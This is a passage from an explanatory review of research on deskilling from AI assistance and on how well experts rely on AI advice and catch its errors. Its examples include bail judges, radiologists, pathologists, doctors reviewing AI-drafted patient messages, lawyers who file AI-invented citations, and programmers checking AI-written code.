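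Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors while working, and they probably learned from having to fix them on their own.

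Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions to see how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

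Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of skill to be greater with AI agents that write code without waiting for questions, because some programmers in the experiment learned from having to work out what to ask.

### Giving up sooner

AI may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

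| Last three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

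In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had used it for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, although they may have differed in motivation.

The people without AI had more practice during the experiment, which explains part of the gap. The rest may come from reduced effort, since adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. The experiments don't show how long this effect lasts, because the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss,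 which suggests that some effects last beyond the session.

### What learners can tell us about experts

These short experiments show that AI can deprive people of practice, and that some people try less hard once the AI is removed. They can't show how fast experts lose a skill they have used for decades. Experts have practised far more than someone who spends half an hour with a new programming tool, and a doctor has much stronger reasons to persist with a difficult case than an online participant on fixed pay.

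The results apply more directly to experts who are learning something new. Anthropic describes the programmers in its trial as mostly junior, but more than half had been writing code for at least seven years. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Similarly, a senior doctor who relies on AI to interpret a new kind of scan might never learn to read it, while remaining as good as ever at reading older kinds.

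But AI does not always prevent people from learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more of the flat growths that are easy to overlook, and apparently spent about a minute longer looking.

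The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so a single unusually good or bad doctor could account for much of the difference. If the effect is real, it may depend on what the AI leaves for the trainee to do. Colonoscopy software marks a growth while the trainee is looking at it and a supervisor is there to explain, so the trainee can learn from each mark. A programmer whose AI assistant writes the whole program learns nothing from it without studying the result. Even so, an editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to rely too heavily on the colonoscopy software, which would hide their lack of skill until someone takes it away.

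### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some loss of skill is harmless, and few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise a task less because AI does it reliably can turn their attention to something more useful. For example, a doctor who spends less effort spotting adenomas could make sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

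That condition is hard to meet if doctors are also supposed to check the AI. Suppose the software is right in 95% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 20 errors and introduces about 10, which raises accuracy to 96.1%. If years of relying on the software reduce the share of errors caught to 20%, the reviewer corrects only 10, and review barely improves accuracy. At 10%, review lowers accuracy. The hospital might not notice the decline if it only counts overrides.

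Checking does not always require the skill that the machine replaced. Someone with a calculator can catch a misplaced decimal point by estimating the answer, without being able to do long division. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they left code writing out of their quiz. They expect that programmers will need less detailed knowledge of how to write code, but will still need to read it, understand its design and find its errors. It is hard to see an easier check for adenomas, because the only way to notice one that the software missed is to look for it, which is the task the software was supposed to help with.

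An institution could also accept the loss of skill and stop relying on reviewers. Emanuel and colleagues cite deskilling as one reason to let AI work alone. Letting it do so makes sense only where the AI is good enough without review and someone has a plan for when it breaks down.

### Practice without AI, and prompts to reflect

The obvious remedy is for doctors to keep practising without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals regularly switch the AI off, during routine work or in simulations, and record each doctor's performance with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Recording unaided performance would at least reveal a decline, provided that hospitals also track changes in their patients. Nobody has yet tested whether such sessions prevent a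 decline.

The existing studies give mixed hints about whether regular practice without AI prevents deskilling. Doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI, yet only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. Either unaided practice is not enough to prevent deskilling, or it worked in Japan and something else caused the Polish decline. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to different amounts of practice without AI. It would have to enforce the assignments, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway.

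If the AI helps doctors find dangerous growths, switching it off could also harm patients. Simulations avoid that problem, but doctors may concentrate harder in them than on an ordinary working day, so good results would not guarantee that they stay vigilant with patients.

There is even less evidence that prompts to reflect preserve skill. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori suggest that techniques which make doctors think for themselves might help restore critical thinking, but they cite no trial showing that such prompts prevent skill loss. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Lenharo. Rinta-Kahila recommends that people notice how much of their thinking they hand over to AI and question its output. This advice is sensible but also untested.

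The best evidence for a remedy comes from a randomised trial of high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed to guide them through the problems reduced the harm but did not remove it. Professionals could use AI in a similar way while they learn, asking for hints before answers. Liu and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because the complete answer is always available and people will still be tempted to ask for it.

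## Whether experts trust AI advice too much or too little

An expert who cannot tell good AI advice from bad will both override good advice and approve bad advice. People who would let the AI decide alone complain about the first mistake, and sceptics of human oversight complain about the second. If the expert trusted the AI less, they would approve fewer of its errors but also reject more of its correct advice.

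The trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues sometimes trusted AI advice too much and sometimes too little, and could do both in a single decision. Overall, they gave up a right answer for an AI teammate's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in only 3.9%. But each team had two AI teammates. When one agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players missed the right answer 64.5% of the time, trusting the first AI too much and the second too little.

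### Measuring reliance

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They can record three things for each case: the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use these records to calculate two rates:

share corrected = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

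share kept = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A low share corrected indicates under-reliance, and a low share kept indicates over-reliance. Both rates leave out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. The share kept therefore differs from the catch rate. If a radiologist would miss a cancer with or without the software, the catch rate falls but the share kept does not change.

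Suppose that a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and that the AI is right in 60 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept | Switches to the AI's answer | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell good advice from bad | 36 of 60 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 60 | 52 |
| Usually can | 52 of 60 (87%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 60 | 84 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 100 | 60 |

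Reviewers can follow the AI as often as it is right and still follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose two reviewers each disagree with the AI in 100 cases, the AI is right in 60 of them, and both reviewers switch to its answer 60 times. The first cannot tell good advice from bad, and so wrongly switches in 24 cases and wrongly refuses to switch in another 24. That leaves 52 right answers, fewer than the 60 that always following the AI would give. The second is more discerning and gets 84 right.

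In yes-or-no tasks, adding how often people switch to right advice to how often they reject wrong advice gives a quick test of whether they can tell the two apart. If they switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the total is 100%, however much they trust the machine. A higher total means they can tell the difference to some extent.

By this test, the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had almost no discernment. The researchers recruited 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 29.6% of their wrong first answers and kept 71.9% of their right ones, a total of 101.5%. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people kept about 70% of their wrong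 answers when the advice was right, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers. Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They corrected 38.9% of their wrong answers and kept 69.5% of their right ones. These rates add up to about 108%, compared with 100% if they had changed right and wrong answers equally often, which suggests they were slightly able to tell which answers to change.

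Comparing the two rates can also show when an intervention increases trust without improving judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people corrected more of their wrong answers when the AI's explanation included examples than when it only highlighted features of the case. But people given examples kept fewer of their right answers than people given no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points but did not measurably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

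### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also judge advice differently because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's, and their pay depended on how accurate the chosen forecaster was. One task used admissions data to forecast how well MBA students would do. Participants who had already seen the algorithm's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

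Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found by contrast that laypeople moved their estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. However, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

These results are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see one fail. Algorithms that predict what someone will do inevitably make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in such predictions, and automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists and someone could in principle find it. Even an excellent model for predicting students' grades will often be visibly wrong, while a diagnostic system's mistakes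 may go unnoticed.

### West Point cadets and the public

Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

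Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures, 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

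The study reports almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But it counted participants as averse if they received correct advice and did not change their answer. The counts suggest that this included people who had no reason to change because their first answer was already correct. The rates are therefore poor evidence that either group was averse to AI.

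Participants' reactions also depended little on whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a human. The adviser's testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. This made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, made the cadets more discerning. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They were much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI.

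### Judges in Virginia

Participants in experiments have little to lose, whereas a judge's decision can send someone to prison. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges could ignore the recommendations that came with the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency with those just above it. The two groups should be almost identical on average, so any difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation.

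People who narrowly qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges were clearly paying attention to the recommendations, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison received one.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders eligible for the scores with those who were not, before and after the courts adopted them. The scores changed who went to prison but not how many people did, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

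One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants. The software gave these defendants high scores because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame for their crimes. After the courts adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

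A judge who overrides a score for this reason may fully accept its prediction. The score measures only the risk of reoffending, while the judge also cares about what the defendant deserves, so counting every such override as under-reliance would be misleading. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find in the published version of their study that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing.

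### Bail judges and the skilled minority

Bail decisions are a better test of accuracy because the judge's legal task can be much narrower. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in an American city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there are supposed to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

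It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant below a given risk score had been released.

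They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for example, they estimated the misconduct among the 85% with the lowest risk scores. This way, a lenient judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but released more of them would be rated equal to it, not worse.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The algorithm itself was only slightly better than chance. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone and 13.8% if it had released only those the algorithm recommended.

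The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others said they gave more to demographic factors such as race.

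The less skilled judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants in later cases. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct. Meehl's broken-leg problem seems to apply to most of the judges, who saw exceptions where there were none, but a minority could recognise real ones.

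### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Evidence from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Software gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, but a fault made it treat some information about families as zero, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been.

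Staff made up for many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

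Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The only clear sign of correction was in the highest range, where the software could label an investigation mandatory and staff needed a supervisor's approval to refuse one. They ordered an investigation for 66% of all calls with this label, and for 57% of those given it in error. Staff may have been more worried about leaving a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly.

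Before the software was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that it would have placed in the mandatory category. Afterwards they investigated 71% of the calls in that category, so they were not simply ignoring the software.

But the staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which contained the correct information. Anyone who gives some weight to such evidence will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting a fault. This protection is still valuable, but it depends on staff having their own evidence and knowing how to interpret it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had learned to screen calls before the software existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

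### What pushes experts one way or the other

Expertise generally makes people more likely to keep their own answer. In the trivia tournaments, strong teams tended to rely on AI too little and weak teams too much. When players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. But keeping their own answer helps experts only if they are usually right when they disagree with the AI. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave useful evidence from the AI too little weight.

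Having information the machine lacks is a good reason to override it, but it can also give people false confidence. All the bail judges had such information, and most of them used it badly. The hotline staff may have done better because much of their information was directly relevant to the risk the score was supposed to measure.

Fear of blame can make people rely on AI advice too much or too little. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge, whereas hardly anyone will notice a harmless person who stays in jail. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright tested this idea with bail decisions in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges there already saw risk scores, but in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations for cases that scored below a cut-off (Plausibly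 Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

Something similar may have happened in Virginia with a separate risk score for sex offenders. The state designed it to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient. In such cases, experts may often agree with the machine more because of their incentives than because they trust it.

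People can lose trust in a machine when they see it make errors, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, but not always at the right time. In another part of the trivia tournaments, AI teammates could answer without permission unless the players muted them. Gor and colleagues compared the players' choices with the best choices in hindsight. Players muted an AI too late in 73% of cases. In 18%, they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average. Many professionals rarely find out that a machine was wrong, so their trust may grow whether or not that is justified. This may be one reason the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of their AI's positive findings over time.

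People also seem more likely to resist advice if they have already committed to an answer. Schemmer and colleagues' participants answered first and then kept about 70% of their answers when the AI disagreed, whether those answers were right or wrong. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw the AI's rating alongside the scan, and wrong ratings often misled them. The comparison is not conclusive because the studies differ in many other ways, but it suggests that researchers who ask for a first answer will tend to find under-reliance, and those who show the advice immediately will tend to find over-reliance. Recording a first answer, which is necessary to measure reliance properly, may therefore make people rely on the AI less.

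## Which machine errors reviewers catch and which they miss

A reviewer may catch most of a machine's errors of one type and few of another. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the type of error matters in an experiment with 2,784 American adults recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

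| What was wrong with the figure | How to check it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A slip such as two digits swapped | Look for the number in the table | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | Compare the row and column headings | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to count | Understand the rules and apply them | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants had the information to catch the last sort of error, but applying a rule takes more thought than matching numbers. One correct figure also looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. When advice is hard to check, people can reject correct answers as well as miss errors. The study used only a few tables, so these percentages partly reflect how hard each table was.

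Extra work had mixed effects in this experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence that such work deters people from correcting errors. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. Those with the extra work missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this small advantage disappeared in a fuller analysis. If a machine is usually right, a similar reluctance to make changes could even improve the final result.

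Offering a small bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so most errors do not seem to have made them look harder. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

Professionals also have trouble with advice that is hard to check. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically in diagnosis, where checking the advice was complicated. This suggests that divided attention is not the whole explanation. They concluded that the mental load of the decision matters, although few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical test against people without the system. One result from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* does not fit this conclusion well. Participants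 missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions made this worse.

### Court filings with the evidence attached

Review worked much better in the default-judgment study by Worledge and colleagues. After 80 minutes of training, each law student reviewed 12 debt cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether each filing met seven legal requirements. The last two columns below show how many defects in the filings, such as a missing document, the students caught.

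| Requirement | Accuracy, students alone | Accuracy, assistant alone | Accuracy, students with assistant | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Proof of the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Proof of the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
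| Proof of every sale of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | no defects | no defects |
| Signed declaration under oath | 97% | 98% | 99% | no defects | no defects |

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the accuracy figures are consistent with this. On the debtor's address, for example, the assistant was wrong in about 22 of 204 reviews and the students who used it in about 16, so they must have corrected at least six more mistakes than they introduced. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the margins were small and could be due to chance. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided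 students had judged correctly.

The assistant's quotations made its mistakes easy to check. The software had discarded any quotation it could not find in the filing, so students only had to judge whether the remaining ones met the requirement. Students with the assistant spent 34% less time than those without it checking whether the last payment was recent enough.

Quotations are less useful for finding omissions. To confirm that a debt buyer owns a debt, a reviewer has to check that the filing documents every sale, and quoting the record of one sale does not show that another is missing. Students caught three of the six omissions both with and without the assistant. This sample is too small to establish that quotations don't help, but the result is a reason to test omissions separately.

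The Los Angeles court's staff may do better or worse than the students, because they have reviewed hundreds of these cases but have less than half the time for each. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could also show whether staff keep reading the quotations once they are used to the assistant.

### Time pressure and confidence

Time pressure may make experts rely more on advice they have no time to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first worked alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown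 for half the images.

The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. On average, it reduced the error in participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they did.

The researchers also checked whether participants put each sample on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that line, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. A more accurate estimate can still lead to a worse decision. If the true figure is 26%, moving from 32% to 24% reduces the error from six points to two but puts the sample on the wrong side.

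The 38 harmful switches were about 7% of all estimates made with AI. Rosbach and colleagues attribute them to automation bias, but experts often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches may be due to this ordinary variation.

The countdown did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 with it and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as follows:

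reliance = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

Someone who moves from 40% to 30% when the AI's estimate is 20% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. A countdown imperfectly reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's day, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. So did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though the evidence for this was borderline. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, possibly because agreeing with it made them feel confident. If so, a hospital can't treat a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer as a sign that the reviewer checked it.

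### Messages that leave out the danger

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

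At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis error. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as evidence of careful review would overestimate the catch rate.

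The effort of checking explains some of these failures better than others. To notice the missing warning about a blood clot, a doctor has to read the patient's message and think about what could be wrong, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. But the misspelt drug name was as easy to check as the swapped digits that most of Beck and colleagues' participants caught. Those participants judged a single number, whereas the doctors had to decide whether a whole message was good enough to send. The experiment with doctors had no group who wrote their own replies, so it does not show how many would have missed the danger without a draft.

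Doctors seem warier in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real pilots doctors used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used. Another study compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researchers found that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. If so, doctors save time only if they ignore the drafts or don't edit them properly.

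Reviewers have had more success with automatically transcribed notes. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can compare a misheard word with what the speaker said or must have meant. According to the same paper, omissions may be especially hard to spot, because a fluent note gives no sign that anything is missing.

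### Why lawyers file invented citations

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite court cases an AI invented, even though anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

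Charlotin's database is mostly limited to cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate how often lawyers catch them. The rapid growth in cases may come from wider use of AI and more suspicious judges as well as from careless review.

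Many of the cases had no expert reviewer. Willison quotes an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. These people may not know that AI invents citations, or how to look one up.

Lawyers do know how to check citations, so their failures need another explanation. One is that the time spent checking adds up. Each citation takes little time to check, but a filing may contain dozens, and most will be real. A lawyer who has checked ten and found nothing wrong may see little reason to check the next 20. A citation's form can also mislead. Before LLMs, a complete reference with a plausible volume and page number usually meant that somebody had looked at the case, and experienced lawyers may still read it that way.

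Some lawyers may also think their software has already done the checking. Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Social Science Space found that such tools were behind some of the court incidents, as were ChatGPT and the proofreading tool Grammarly. A lawyer who only asked for a grammar check would have little reason to look for new citations.

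Opposing lawyers are often the better reviewers because they gain from finding a mistake. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. This check could weaken if both sides rely on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides were using it.

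Invented cases are also the easiest false authorities to find. Social Science Space reports that the incidents often involved real cases that the filing misrepresented. To catch these, a reviewer has to read the judgment and understand what the court decided. If lawyers start using software to confirm that every citation exists, misrepresented cases will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

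### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have an advantage over most reviewers because they can run what the AI has written. If the program crashes or fails a test, they learn of the error without having to spot it in the code. But tests reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for, so a program can pass every test and still let one customer see another's records.

Security flaws are an example of errors that normal use does not reveal. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave programmers several security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study used a very early assistant, so it is poor evidence of how often today's systems make such mistakes. The misplaced confidence may persist with newer assistants, since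 working code looks the same whether or not it is secure.

AI can also write the tests, which takes less work but makes them less independent of the code. Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders over £100, and the AI wrongly includes orders of exactly £100. If it writes a test based on the same misreading, the program will pass. To catch the error, the reviewer has to compare the test with the shop's rule, which is like the rule-based checking that Beck and colleagues' participants found difficult.

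### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

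Experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The study did not involve AI, but the effect may also apply to people checking a very accurate system, because its errors are rare too.

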